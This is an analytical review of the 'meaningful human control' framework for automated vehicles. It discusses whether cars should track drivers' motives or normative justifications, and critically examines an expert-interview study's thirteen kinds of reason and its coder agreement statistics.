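In 2020, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treated dividing reasons into classes as optional, so the fixed set of four that Suryana credits to them is a later simplification of their scale.

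The continuous version allows any number of intermediate reasons and does not require deciding exactly where a plan becomes a manoeuvre, so it better describes how reasons relate to each other. It is less useful for research because two people reading the same interview would have no labels to compare.

Calvert and Mecacci changed the meaning of proximity slightly in the same year. They described it as how closely "in time and space" agents and their reasons influence the system's behaviour, without mentioning complexity. Including space makes sense when comparing a driver with a distant government. Taken literally, however, it would wrongly make a legislator's reasons more proximal when the legislator stands beside the road.

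In their 2024 study of Tesla drivers, Suryana and colleagues used a list instead of a scale, with one example for each kind of reason: respecting regulations (moral), going home (strategic), overtaking (tactical) and steering (operational). They added that if a driver has a tactical reason to change lanes smoothly, the car should change lanes in a way the driver considers smooth. The list is easy to apply to what drivers say about their cars, but it doesn't help with borderline cases because it gives no criteria.

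The 2025 preprint added the criteria, so readers could see why a reason belonged in a category and object if its timing or level of abstraction seemed wrong. Including the human agent also connected the categories to the question of whose reasons count. But a reason may meet one criterion for a category and fail another, and the preprint has no rule for deciding which criterion matters most.

The journal version, which appeared online in December 2025, relies mostly on time instead. In it, Suryana and colleagues place reasons on a temporal scale according to how close they are to influencing an action. The dissertation keeps this approach. A single scale is simpler and removes the unexplained criterion of complexity.

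But time alone does not produce the four categories, because the temporal scale has only three steps (real-time, trip-level and long-term). Suryana and colleagues also plot the categories and the temporal scale on separate axes of one diagram, which would be redundant if one determined the other. Their definitions still describe moral reasons as abstract and strategic reasons as belonging to the driver. Abstraction and the human agent therefore still help define the categories, although the general description no longer names them as criteria.

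The journal version also renamed the first category from "moral" to "normative", and the dissertation uses the new name. The preprint had already used "normative" for the corresponding level of vehicle behaviour. The change has not become standard. *CARE Drive* (2026), which proposes a way to test whether AI models that process images and text respond to human reasons when making driving decisions, still refers to moral, strategic, tactical and operational levels.

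The new name suits laws and customs better, because few people would call a rule about lane markings a moral principle. It also avoids confusion with the tracking condition as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state it, where "moral" describes everything the system has to track, not just one of the four categories.

In philosophy, a "normative reason" is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it motivates anyone. Suryana and colleagues use the term in this sense when they define reasons in general, and also use it as the name of their first category. A child running into the road is a normative reason to brake in the philosophical sense, but they classify reasons for braking as operational.

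## Whether the categories sort motives or justifications

A driver is late for a meeting and wants to speed. Being late explains why the driver wants to speed, but it doesn't settle whether speeding is a good idea. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move a person to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act.

On Donald Davidson's influential account, a motivating reason is a pair of mental states, here the desire to be on time and the belief that driving faster will help. Normative reasons, on the usual view, are facts. If the meeting does start at nine, that fact counts a little in favour of driving faster, but the fact that children are walking to school along the road counts heavily against it.

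If the driver has misread the calendar and the meeting actually starts at ten, the motivating reason is the same as before, but there is no longer a normative reason to speed. Conversely, ice on the next bend is a normative reason to slow down, even for a driver who hasn't noticed it and so has no motive to slow down.

### Which kind a car should track

The tracking condition requires a car to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Veluwenkamp (2022) pointed out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that "reasons" here could mean motives or justifications, and that researchers applying the condition mostly meant motives. A 2018 paper on truck platooning, for example, used "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain behaviour.

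Veluwenkamp's main example is Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, the source of the proximity scale (its journal issue is dated 2020). The scale orders intentions, plans, values and norms, and he objects that strictly speaking none of these is a reason. A reason usually accompanies an intention to steer right, but the intention is not itself that reason. People also form intentions that conflict with the reasons they have, so a designer needs to know whether to build for intentions or for reasons.

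Mecacci and Santoni de Sio adopted Anscombe's approach, which can explain a foolish action as well as a wise one. Their wording shifts between explaining an action and justifying it. They list the intentions and plans that could explain why a car steers right, then call them "good and relevant reasons" for wanting it to do so. Whether they are good depends on facts the explanation leaves out, such as whether there is a lorry in the way.

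Veluwenkamp defends the normative reading by appealing to Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which the tracking condition came from. On their account, a person controls an action only if the process that produces it enables the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and leads them to act on those reasons in some. The account should separate people who control what they do from people who don't, such as an addict with an irresistible craving. The addict has motivating reasons, a desire for the high and a belief that the drug will bring it, and acts on them very reliably. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would count as having it. But the addict can't respond to the reasons for stopping, which are normative.

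A car that sped up whenever its passenger grew impatient would be in a similar position. Its speed would vary with a human motive, even when the car was passing a school.

The argument applies only if meaningful human control owes some of its plausibility to theories of individual responsibility. Defenders of the 2018 theory can hardly reject that condition, given the theory's origins.

The 2018 theory counts even the commander of an unlawful attack as in control, so the normative reading would conflict with it if that reading equated control with good behaviour. Fischer and Ravizza's account avoids this conflict because it requires people to act on the relevant reasons only in some circumstances, so someone can be in control and still do wrong. This standard seems too lenient for a car, which nobody should license if it responds to pedestrians only some of the time.

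Some philosophers, called reason internalists, hold that normative reasons depend on motivation. Veluwenkamp answers that many of them tie reasons to the motivations people would have under ideal conditions, so a car that tracks actual intentions still tracks the wrong thing. Against internalists who tie reasons to actual motivations, he claims only to have made a hidden assumption explicit.

Veluwenkamp would keep the proximity scale but apply it to proximal and distal *normative* reasons. One of the researchers he criticises had suggested to him that proximal reasons might simply be the motivating ones and distal reasons the normative ones. This would fit the four categories, with justifications in the moral category and motives in the other three. Veluwenkamp rejects the suggestion because both motivating and normative reasons can be proximal or distal. For example, wanting to do well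 at work is a distal motive, and ice twenty metres ahead is a proximal normative reason to brake.

### Reasons that belong to everyone

The second half of Veluwenkamp's paper is about the drawbacks of the normative reading. If I should visit my mother because she is my mother, my reason is agent-relative, since it refers to me. If I should visit her only because the visit would produce some amount of happiness, my reason is agent-neutral. It applies to anyone who could produce that happiness, and I would have equally strong reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. On classical utilitarianism all moral reasons are agent-neutral, and on many other theories a large share of them are.

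Veluwenkamp's argument has three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.

He concludes that meaningful human control, as its proponents first defended it, is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

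For the first premise, he imagines a drone that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. The rule may be admirable, but if the drone kills someone unjustly, the rule doesn't identify anyone to hold responsible. For the second, he quotes Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who wrote that identifying whose reasons are involved helps determine who is in control. The third holds because an agent-neutral reason for the operator is equally a reason for the designer, so a car's response to it doesn't single out either of them.

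A utilitarian could reply that the designer can address a danger by changing the software, while the driver can address the same danger by braking. That distinguishes their duties, but it doesn't establish whose reason the car responded to when it braked.

Motives avoid the problem because they are mental states, and every mental state belongs to someone. The two halves of the paper are therefore in tension, because normative reasons fit the theory of responsibility better, but motives make it easier to identify a particular person.

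Veluwenkamp sees three options for defenders of the framework. They could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would mean rejecting many moral theories. They could return to motives, but would then need to base the framework on something other than theories of individual responsibility. Or they could assign responsibility using only the tracing condition, not tracking, the option he finds most plausible.

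If Veluwenkamp is right, the four categories would have a different purpose. Labelling a reason "lawmaker", as the expert study does, might show who typically speaks for it, but it would not show who is to blame when the car fails to act on it.

### The replies

Neither Mecacci nor Santoni de Sio seems to have answered in print, although Veluwenkamp thanks Santoni de Sio for comments on a draft. They and four others wrote the opening chapter of a handbook, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), which does not cite Veluwenkamp's paper or discuss the distinction. Little can be inferred from this omission, since the editors say they do not want to settle on one notion of meaningful human control.

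Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, defends using "reason" loosely, as a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values, which lets designers in different fields include whatever matters in theirs. He cites Veluwenkamp but leaves open which kinds of reason the tracking condition covers.

His own example suggests that a designer soon has to settle the question. He writes that a car might follow a passenger's instructions about the destination but ignore the passenger's goal of causing a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane. Both are motives of the same person. To follow one and ignore the other, the designer needs a view about normative reasons, that is, about which of the two motives counts in favour of an action.

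Baum and colleagues give the fullest reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which is about AI agents. They accept the normative reading and agree that it cuts across the proximity scale. They answer the problem of agent-neutral reasons by arguing that people have many of their reasons through their roles. For example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. Confidentiality may ultimately rest on reasons that anyone has, but it binds her as a member of her institution, so when the agent keeps a manuscript private, it is tracking *her* reason. They admit that this limits the framework to cases where someone occupies such a role.

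City traffic fits that limit only partly. Carmakers, licensed drivers and legislators have roles with duties attached, but a pedestrian has delegated nothing to the car, and everyone has reason not to run the pedestrian over. The carmaker does seem to have this reason *as* a carmaker. But then the role identifies the responsible party and tracking adds little, which is close to the option Veluwenkamp preferred.

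### Testing the four categories

Moral reasons fit the normative reading easily. A law that gives pedestrians priority is a reason to yield whether or not the driver cares about it. Customs need more caution, because a local habit of speeding can influence many drivers without justifying their speeding.

Strategic reasons, such as a passenger's plan to be home by six, look like motives because they are states of mind, but one person's motive can also be a fact that counts in favor of someone else's action. A customer's order is a good reason for a waiter to bring soup, and a passenger's request to go home is a good reason for a car's designers to have it drive there. Other reasons can outweigh the request, and some wishes, such as the wish to cause a traffic jam, give the designers no reason at all.

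The ambiguity is worst at the operational level. Suppose a drunk driver intends to steer left, into oncoming traffic. If operational reasons are intentions, a car that carries out this intention has tracked an operational reason. If they are justifications, the driver had no operational reason to steer left and a strong one not to.

### Two definitions in the expert study

Suryana and colleagues sided with Veluwenkamp. Their 2025 preprint defines reasons as normative reasons or factual considerations that justify actions, "rather than motivational reasons", and credits him with the distinction. The category definitions that follow are inconsistent with this because they define operational reasons as control actions such as braking, and an action cannot be the reason for itself.

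The 2026 version removes that oddity but introduces another. Suryana repeats that the reasons in the study are normative, but two pages later defines strategic and tactical reasons as "motivations or intentions" and operational reasons as immediate ones. Even the category now called "normative" consists of "motivations grounded in moral values, legal rules, or social expectations". This is probably because the general definition follows Veluwenkamp, while the categories follow Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, whose usage Veluwenkamp was criticising.

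The conflict probably did limited harm to the first part of the study. The interviewer asked the experts what automated vehicles *should* consider, and the researchers separated the behaviour an expert recommended, such as slowing near pedestrians, from the justification for it, such as protecting vulnerable road users. This procedure collects justifications, or at least what experts take to be justifications, however the categories are defined.

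For the video of a car behind a cyclist, however, the preprint's questionnaire asks what the people in traffic will do next and what their reasons are. A sensible answer gives a motive. An expert might say that the passenger will want the car to overtake because of a meeting, without thinking that the meeting justifies crossing a double yellow line.

Earlier work from the same group leaned further towards motives. In *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), the study of Tesla drivers, the driver's own opinion determines whether a lane change was smooth enough. That is a fair standard for comfort, but it would be a poor one for safety, because a driver can be content with a lane change that cuts off a motorcyclist.

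### Sorting facts instead of intentions

The obvious fix is to replace each intention with the fact that would justify the action. The table shows this for a car that needs 32 metres to stop gently and is approaching a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting.

| Category | As a motive | As a justifying fact |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Wanting to obey the priority rule | The law gives the pedestrian priority |
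| Strategic | Wanting to arrive by nine | The meeting starts at nine |
| Tactical | Intending to let the pedestrian go first | The pedestrian is waiting to cross |
| Operational | Intending to brake now | The crossing is 35 metres away |

The right-hand column has two practical advantages. A car can detect a pedestrian and measure a distance, but it can usually only guess what people intend. The column also still applies to a driverless car, where perhaps nobody intends to brake.

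But levels belong to actions, not facts. The fact that the crossing is 35 metres away favours no action unless someone is waiting there, and the waiting pedestrian is a reason to yield, to brake and to respect the priority rule. A repaired scheme would therefore have to sort pairs of facts and the actions they favour, so that "someone is waiting, so yield" is tactical and "someone is waiting, so brake now" is operational.

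The moral category is then no longer a fourth level. Avoiding harm can justify choosing a different route, yielding or braking, so "moral" describes the kind of justification, while the other three labels describe the size of the action. Asking separately what sort of consideration a reason is and which action it supports would work better than using one list. Suryana's dissertation already does part of this by separating the categories used for reasons from the behavioural levels at which the car acts on them.

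No table of facts could be complete, however. Baum and colleagues adopt as a working assumption Jonathan Dancy's view that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Heavy rain is normally a reason to slow down, but it is hardly one while the car is still clearing a level crossing. Somebody has to judge what each fact counts for in each setting, and for an automated car much of that judging happens during design.

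A repaired scheme would still include intentions, especially for partially automated driving. When a driver stamps on the brake, the car should normally slow at once, without first checking whether the driver is right. The driver may have seen something the sensors missed, and the driver is in charge of supervising the car. Both facts are reasons to obey. They are much weaker reasons when the driver is drunk and steering into oncoming traffic, but a scheme that lists only the driver's intention, under "operational", cannot distinguish the two cases.

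## Expert interviews: thirteen kinds of reason

Suryana and colleagues asked people who work on automated vehicles which reasons matter on an ordinary road, a question that remains open even after deciding whether a car should track motives or justifications. In *Expert Perspectives into Automated Vehicle Motion Planning Aligned with Human Reasons*, Suryana (2023) had set three aims for the project: to identify the relevant people and their reasons in particular traffic scenarios, to see how those reasons should influence the car's planned path, and to measure how far a car takes them into account. The interviews served the first two aims, and the third was left to computer models.

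The finished study is in the 2026 volume of *Transportation Research Interdisciplinary Perspectives*. Suryana's dissertation dates the article to 2024, which must be a mistake, since the journal received the manuscript in June 2025.

### Who took part and what they heard

The researchers invited 35 experts, and 18 agreed to an interview. Twelve were academics, in fields that included ethics, law, human factors and user experience. The other six worked in industry, three of them as consultants. On average they reported more than five years of direct involvement in developing automated vehicles. Only one listed the algorithms that plan a car's movements as their expertise, and only one specialised in law.

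The researchers recruited the first participants from their own professional networks, and some of those participants recommended others. This is a sensible way to reach specialists, but people tend to recommend colleagues who work on similar problems. The invitation also described the study as being about trade-offs in overtaking, so some experts may have been thinking about overtaking before the interviews began.

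Each interview took place online and was planned to last 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewer shared a questionnaire on screen, read the questions aloud and stepped in only when an expert asked for clarification. This kept the interviewer's opinions out of the answers, but it also meant that the interviewer asked no follow-up questions, such as whether an expert who mentioned comfort meant comfort over the whole trip or on one sharp bend.

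The thirteen kinds of reason come from three open questions:

1. What should automated vehicles consider when planning a manoeuvre? (The experts were to give one detailed example.)
2. Which moral aspects should they consider?
3. How might these aspects affect the plan?

The experts saw the video of a car stuck behind a cyclist only afterwards.

The second question asks for moral reasons by name, and the third follows on from it. No question asks for strategic, tactical or operational reasons. The experts' many moral answers are therefore poor evidence that they care more about morality than about, say, punctuality. The phrase "planning a manoeuvre" also points towards the tactical level, because that level consists of manoeuvres.

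### From an answer to a category

If an expert said that a car should slow down near pedestrians because they are easily hurt, and brake gently so that its passengers don't feel sick, the researchers would split this answer into two statements. In each, they would separate the recommended behaviour, which they call a "consideration", from the reason for it. They would then note whose reason it is and assign it to one or more of the four categories. A reason that combined fairness with efficient travel, for example, could be classed as both moral and strategic.

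When experts did not give a reason for a recommendation, the researchers inferred one from the rest of the answer. This is an accepted technique in qualitative research, but it means some of the reported reasons are the researchers' reconstructions.

One author drew up the initial list of reasons and expectations. Authors then coded it independently and discussed their differences, which were large for some categories, until they agreed. They also grouped statements on similar topics, and these groups became the thirteen kinds of reason.

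The researchers took the four categories from a theory before the interviews began. This is directed content analysis, which *Three Approaches to Qualitative Content Analysis* (Hsieh and Shannon, 2005) distinguishes from the conventional approach, where the categories come directly from the text. The interview study does not mention a separate category for statements that fitted none of the four. The interviews can therefore show that researchers are able to sort experts' reasons under these headings, but not that four is the right number. The thirteen kinds of reason more plausibly came from the experts, since the researchers had no fixed list of them.

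The published dataset, *Processed data from expert interviews on reasons and principles* (2025), includes the lists of reasons and the figures for agreement between coders. It leaves out the raw interviews on legal and ethical grounds, so nobody outside the team can compare an inferred reason with what the expert said.

### The thirteen kinds

The table uses the journal version's names for the reasons, which are shorter than the preprint's ("rule compliance" was "regulatory compliance", for instance). Its columns are the behavioural levels at which the car would act on a reason. After coding the reasons, the researchers assigned them to these levels in a separate step, which they call exploratory. Brackets show the agents they linked to the behaviour, and a dagger (†) marks an entry that is based on one expert.

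| Kind of reason | Normative | Strategic | Tactical | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Obey traffic law (lawmakers) | – | Be a predictable "good driver" (road users) † | Warn of and record red-light running (designers) † |
| Social appropriateness | Visibly respect shared norms (road users, public, local community) | – | Drive courteously, without threatening anyone (road users) | – |
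| Environmental impact | Reduce emissions (public, designers) † | Keep traffic flowing smoothly (designers) † | – | – |
| Fairness | Treat people equally; protect vulnerable people and animals (public, road users) | Avoid lanes that exclude people; provide safety functions for all (designers) | Adjust driving to shield vulnerable road users (vulnerable road users) † | – |
| Efficiency | – | Balance speed with an efficient trip; respect a wish to arrive sooner (designers, occupants) | Avoid excessive caution that disrupts traffic (road users) † | – |
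| Acceptance | – | Keep passengers safe and comfortable (occupants) † | Drive in ways passengers accept (occupants) † | – |
| Cultural adaptation | Keep to the law despite unsafe local habits (lawmakers, local community) † | Adapt to regional traffic behaviour (designers, road users) † | Yield as local people expect (road users) † | – |
| Safety | Adapt speed where that is safer (designers, public) † | Limit speed near pedestrians; avoid needless manoeuvres; plan for sensor failure (road users) | Overtake and merge safely; leave more room when the view is blocked (road users, vulnerable road users) | Detect and signal sudden obstructions (designers) † |
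| Interaction management | Communicate transparently (designers, public) † | Distinguish reactive from goal-driven actions (designers) † | Predict what others will do and signal manoeuvres (occupants, road users, vulnerable road users) | – |
| Comfort | – | Weigh comfort with safety and efficiency (designers, occupants) † | Brake and merge smoothly (occupants, road users) | – |
| Continuous control | – | – | – | Monitor the surroundings constantly (designers) † |
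| Control transition | – | – | – | Warn the driver clearly and in time to take over (designers, occupants) † |
| Vigilance and readiness | – | – | – | Do not depend on the driver staying alert; manage engagement (designers, occupants) † |

Ten of the thirteen kinds of reason appear at more than one level, and only safety appears at all four. The other three (continuous control, control transition, and vigilance and readiness) appear only at the operational level.

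Efficiency, for example, is a reason that supports actions of different sizes. One expert wanted the car to consider a passenger's wish to get home sooner, which could affect the route and driving style for the whole trip. Another warned against unnecessary stops and excessive yielding, which frustrate the drivers behind. A developer who treated efficiency as purely strategic and left it to the route planner would serve the passenger's wish but would not prevent the car from hesitating at every junction. The table's rows and columns separate the kind of reason from the size of the action reasonably well.

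The evidence for this spread is weaker than "ten out of thirteen" suggests. Environmental impact has two entries, but both come from one safety consultant, who thought that smoother driving would reduce emissions. The researchers put the lower emissions under normative and the smoother traffic under strategic, so a goal and the means to it count as two levels. Both entries for acceptance also come from one person, though the table and the text identify different experts. Only one expert raised safety at the normative level, and only one at the operational level. Without those two people, safety would appear at only two levels, the same as comfort.

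### Rule compliance and fairness up close

Four experts wanted the car to follow traffic law, each for a different reason. One thought the rules reflect shared norms that shape what the public expects, and another simply cited legal obligation. A third argued that the rules remain a stable guide when it is unclear what morality requires. The legal specialist thought that following them spares the car from choosing between conflicting options.

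"Rule compliance" names something the car does, so by the study's own distinction it is closer to a consideration than to a reason. The reasons are things like predictability and respect for public expectations, and a car could satisfy one without the other. If all the drivers on a road ignore a certain rule, a car that follows it may respect the law and still surprise them. Interaction management and control transition also name activities, whereas fairness, safety and comfort name things that could justify an activity. The list of thirteen mixes the two, so a designer can't treat every row as a reason for what the car does.

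The operational entry for rule compliance is also an odd fit. One expert suggested that the car could warn nearby vehicles of serious violations, such as someone running a red light, and record them so that responsibility could be assigned. This mostly concerns other people's compliance, and it seems to serve the tracing condition more than the tracking condition, which the interviews were meant to explore.

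The six experts who raised fairness had rather different concerns. One wanted pedestrians and occupants to receive the same consideration whatever their wealth or identity. Another wanted the car to adjust its driving to protect those most at risk, such as cyclists. These demands are compatible if equal treatment means exposing people to similar risks, because a cyclist needs more room than a lorry driver to be equally safe, but they conflict if it means driving the same way around everybody.

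Other concerns under fairness have little to do with how a car drives. One expert worried that lanes reserved for automated vehicles would exclude people who couldn't afford one, and the legal specialist objected to selling important safety features only in premium models. No choice of manoeuvre could address either problem, because the road authority decides which lanes to build and the company decides what to charge. Suryana and colleagues limit their study to decisions about manoeuvres and exclude infrastructure, so the concern about lanes seems to fall outside its scope. Including it shows that experts asked about a car's "moral aspects" may think of the company or the road authority instead of the car.

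A third concern was people who stop paying attention. One expert thought that automated vehicles should not blame or penalise them, and that designers should provide a fallback that keeps people safe when they make mistakes. This view is about who should be responsible as well as about driving. It overlaps with vigilance and readiness, where a traffic psychologist argued that it is unsafe to rely on a driver to stay alert through long periods of automation. The concern about inattention therefore appears in two rows, one at the normative level and one at the operational level.

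### An operational column without steering

The five entries in the operational column cover recording violations, detecting obstructions, monitoring the surroundings, warning the driver and not depending on the driver's attention. Steering and braking are missing, although they are the scheme's standard examples of operational control. Braking appears in the tactical column, where experts wanted the car to brake for someone running a red light and to avoid braking harshly.

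The most likely explanation is the wording of the questions. People asked what a car should consider when *planning* a manoeuvre are unlikely to mention the fine corrections that keep it in its lane. The researchers may also have treated braking for another driver as part of an interaction, which would fit their questionnaire's short definition of "tactical". Either way, the interviews provide very little information about operational reasons in the theory's sense.

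The column's five entries also come from only three experts. The traffic psychologist supplied three, and a researcher who works on road users and infrastructure and a consultant on driving strategy supplied one each.

Two of the five entries, warning the driver and not relying on the driver's attention, make sense only if a human may have to take over. Suryana and colleagues note that these concerns matter most at Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation and less at Levels 4 and 5, where they expect trade-offs between values such as fairness, efficiency and comfort to become more prominent. For a driverless car, the operational column would contain only recording, detecting and monitoring, which supply information to the car or to other people but don't control the car's movement.

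### Whose reasons they are

Lawmakers, the general public and local communities appear only in the normative column, while occupants appear in every column except that one. Suryana and colleagues present this match with the proximity scale as empirical evidence for the framework.

The link between agents and categories was partly built into the method. The study's definitions describe normative reasons as shaped by institutions or society, and the coders considered the agent when choosing a reason's category. A reason that an expert attributed to lawmakers was therefore likely to be coded as normative partly because of that attribution, so finding lawmakers at the normative end of the scale is a weak test of the link.

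The definitions did not predict where designers would appear. They assign strategic reasons to the driver as planner, but the table lists designers in six of the eight strategic entries and occupants in only three. Designers also appear in all five operational entries and three of the seven normative ones. In the experts' view of self-driving cars, designers seem to take over much of the planning that drivers used to do.

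None of the nine tactical entries names designers. Eight name road users or vulnerable road users, which is understandable for behaviour such as merging and yielding, but someone still has to decide how the car merges, usually a designer. The researchers seem to have named the people affected by the behaviour in the tactical column and the people who must provide it in the operational column, so the agents are hard to compare across columns.

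The same ambiguity probably explains a mismatch in the journal version. Suryana and colleagues write that road users, including vulnerable ones, appear at every level from normative to operational, yet no operational entry in their table names them. They base the statement on a diagram that groups the reasons by category, whereas the table sorts the car's behaviour by level. For continuous control, the car should keep monitoring its surroundings so that it is predictable and safe for the people around it. The reason is theirs, even though the designers have to make the monitoring work.

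The study did not recruit anyone to speak as a cyclist, a passenger or a legislator. A table entry marked "vulnerable road users" therefore records the coders' understanding of how an expert thought the car should treat them. Experts may judge a cyclist's safety better than many cyclists can, since they know what the sensors miss, but they are less reliable on what cyclists find threatening or what passengers will put up with. Suryana and colleagues suggest that later studies include regulators, insurers and urban planners, which would add institutional views but still leave out people crossing the road.

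### How far eighteen interviews reach

By the fourteenth interview, all thirteen kinds of reason had come up, and the last four added none. Researchers call this saturation and often treat it as a sign that they have talked to enough people. Suryana and colleagues checked for it only afterwards, because the number of interviews had depended on who was available. They say it makes them more confident in the sample, but do not claim the list is exhaustive.

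The list of thirteen kinds calls for caution because, going by the table, five came from one expert each: environmental impact, acceptance, continuous control, control transition, and vigilance and readiness. Three people account for all five, so the study would have found only eight kinds if those three had declined. Ecologists estimating how many species a survey has missed look at how many turned up only once, since a large share of these suggests that more remain unseen. By the same reasoning, a nineteenth expert could easily have added a fourteenth kind. The kinds that more experts contributed to are better supported. Nine experts contributed to interaction management, eight to safety, and six each to rule compliance and fairness.

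Of the table's 52 cells, 23 are empty, marked "Not mentioned" in the original. Suryana and colleagues warn that this does not mean a reason is impossible at that level. Some of the gaps are easy to fill. Jerky steering makes passengers uncomfortable, so comfort has an operational side, and accelerating hard out of every junction burns fuel, so environmental impact has a tactical one. The experts were asked for one example each and heard no follow-up questions, so an empty cell is only weak evidence that no such reason exists. A developer would need to fill in the empty cells before relying on the table as a checklist.

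The researchers describe their participants as coming from seven countries, but their participant list includes only four: seven people from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from the United Kingdom and one from Israel. They sent invitations to seven countries, but nobody from Italy, Belgium or Japan appears in the list.

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the results reflect mainly Western views. Experts elsewhere would very likely include safety too, but they might rank courtesy or strict obedience to the law quite differently. Experts from cities where motorcycles fill most of the road might also describe interactions that never occurred to this group. A wider sample would test the cultural adaptation row most directly. That row currently rests on two experts, and its most detailed example compares Dutch and Californian cyclists.

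## Where the categories overlap and coders disagree

If the four categories mark real differences between reasons, two people sorting the same list should mostly agree. In the journal version of the expert study, Suryana and colleagues report how often the coders agreed before discussing their choices. The table gives their scores on Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

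| Category | Kappa | Coders compared |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.77 | Coders 1 and 2 |
| Tactical | 0.62 | Coders 1 and 3 |
| Strategic | 0.11 to 0.22 | Pairs not specified |
| Operational | 0.00 to 0.18 | Pairs not specified |

The coders agreed well on moral reasons and fairly well on tactical ones, but poorly on strategic and operational ones. If one coder called a reason strategic or operational, that was little help in predicting what another coder would call it.

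The scores measure only how far coders agreed when sorting reasons from a list that one author had drawn up. Two teams starting from the transcripts could also disagree about what the experts' reasons were, particularly where an expert did not state the reason. The moral and tactical scores each come from one pair of coders, which Suryana and colleagues present as an example, so other pairs may have agreed less.

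### Kappa and rare categories

The psychologist Jacob Cohen designed kappa to discount agreement that comes from luck. Two people who answered yes or no at random would still give the same answer some of the time. The formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both coders gave the same answer. Chance agreement is the share on which they would be expected to match if each had kept their own number of yes answers but assigned them to items at random. If one coder says yes to a share *a* of the items and the other to a share *b*, chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

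This correction can produce a very low score for a category that coders rarely use. The next table shows this with invented numbers. In each row, two coders decide whether a category applies to each of 100 reasons.

| Invented case | Both say yes | Only one says yes | Both say no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare category | 1 | 8 | 91 | 92% | 0.16 |
| Common category, clear | 46 | 8 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 |
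| Common category, unclear | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 0.17 |

In the rare category, each coder says yes five times. Chance agreement is high, at 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, because almost every answer is no. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The same raw agreement of 0.92 on a common category gives a kappa of 0.84.

The operational score may therefore be low because the experts gave so few operational reasons that a handful of mismatches lowered it sharply, or because the coders understood "operational" differently. Suryana and colleagues do not report in the article how many reasons the coders sorted, how often their answers matched or how often each coder used each category. Without those numbers, we can't tell from kappa alone which explanation is right.

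Rarity would not fully excuse the score. In the invented rare case, the coders agreed on only one of the nine reasons that either of them put in the category, and the rest of their agreement was about what did not belong there. Scores from so few cases are also unstable. If the coders still said yes five times each but matched on three reasons instead of one, kappa would rise to 0.58. If rarity does explain the score, we don't know yet whether people can recognise an operational reason.

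Counting each expert once per cell, the study's final table of recommended behaviours contains 14 contributions at the normative level, 12 at the strategic, 22 at the tactical and 5 at the operational. These figures are only a rough guide to what the coders first had in front of them, because they describe car behaviour and the researchers settled them after their discussions. On these figures, rarity is a believable explanation for the operational score but a poor one for the strategic score. Experts raised strategic matters almost as often as normative ones, yet agreement on strategic reasons never rose above 0.22.

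Kappa can be negative even when coders agree on most items. In a related study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), two coders checked which factors appeared in drivers' written comments. Both marked the factor as present in 38 of 57 items, and only one did in the other 19. They agreed two-thirds of the time, but kappa was −0.20, worse than chance, because most answers were yes and chance alone would produce high agreement.

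George and colleagues therefore relied on another measure, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to very rare or very common answers. Their AC1 was 0.54. In the invented table, AC1 would be 0.91 for the rare category and 0.23 for the unclear one, although their kappas are almost identical. Calculating AC1 for the expert interviews would show whether the operational score is more like that of the rare category or the unclear one, though a high AC1 could still come mostly from coders agreeing that the category was absent.

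### What the coders disagreed about

Suryana and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to ambiguous answers and to themes that fit more than one category, such as a reason that could be both moral and strategic. They found operational reasons especially open to interpretation, probably because these reasons depend heavily on context.

Overlap between moral and strategic reasons can lower one category's agreement score more than the other's. Suppose an expert wants the car to drive smoothly in order to cut emissions. One coder marks this as moral, and another marks it as both moral and strategic. Both chose moral, so only the strategic score drops. If coders often used "strategic" as an optional second label, that could explain part of the gap between the moral score of 0.77 and the strategic score of 0.22.

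The interview questions may also have widened the gap, since moral reasons were the only category they mentioned by name. Many answers probably included words like "fair" or "right", so coders may have agreed so often on moral reasons partly because they recognised these words.

Suryana and colleagues also cite research suggesting that disagreement between coders can reveal that a question is subjective, especially when it involves human values. That is a fair general point, but it fits these results poorly. The coders agreed best on the category most closely tied to values. They had more trouble with planning and vehicle control, where differences in personal values should matter less.

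### Several reasons for one manoeuvre

The simplest overlap occurs when several reasons support the same action. In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues give the example of a cautious merge, which might reduce emissions, respect local driving customs and avoid a hazard at once. In the dissertation, Suryana uses a different example from the same safety consultant, who thought that not following rules strictly could sometimes improve safety and reduce environmental harm.

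This is only a minor problem for the categories, because reducing emissions and avoiding a hazard remain different reasons even if one merge serves both. Coders can split the expert's answer into separate statements or give it more than one label.

The overlap causes more trouble for anyone testing a car, because an observer who sees a cautious merge can't tell which reason the car is responding to, and tracking requires more than behaviour that happens to suit a reason. To find out, the observer would have to change one circumstance at a time. For example, if the car merges just as slowly when the road is empty, the hazard from other traffic can't be what slows it.

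### One reason at several levels

A single reason can also lead to actions of very different scale. Efficiency, for example, can affect both the choice of route and the decision to overtake. Suryana adds that efficiency may be operational in some situations. Holding a steady speed instead of repeatedly braking and accelerating might be an example.

Suryana concludes that researchers should distinguish the justification for a behaviour from the level at which the car carries it out. On that view, the passenger's wish to save time could remain a strategic reason even when the car acts on it by overtaking.

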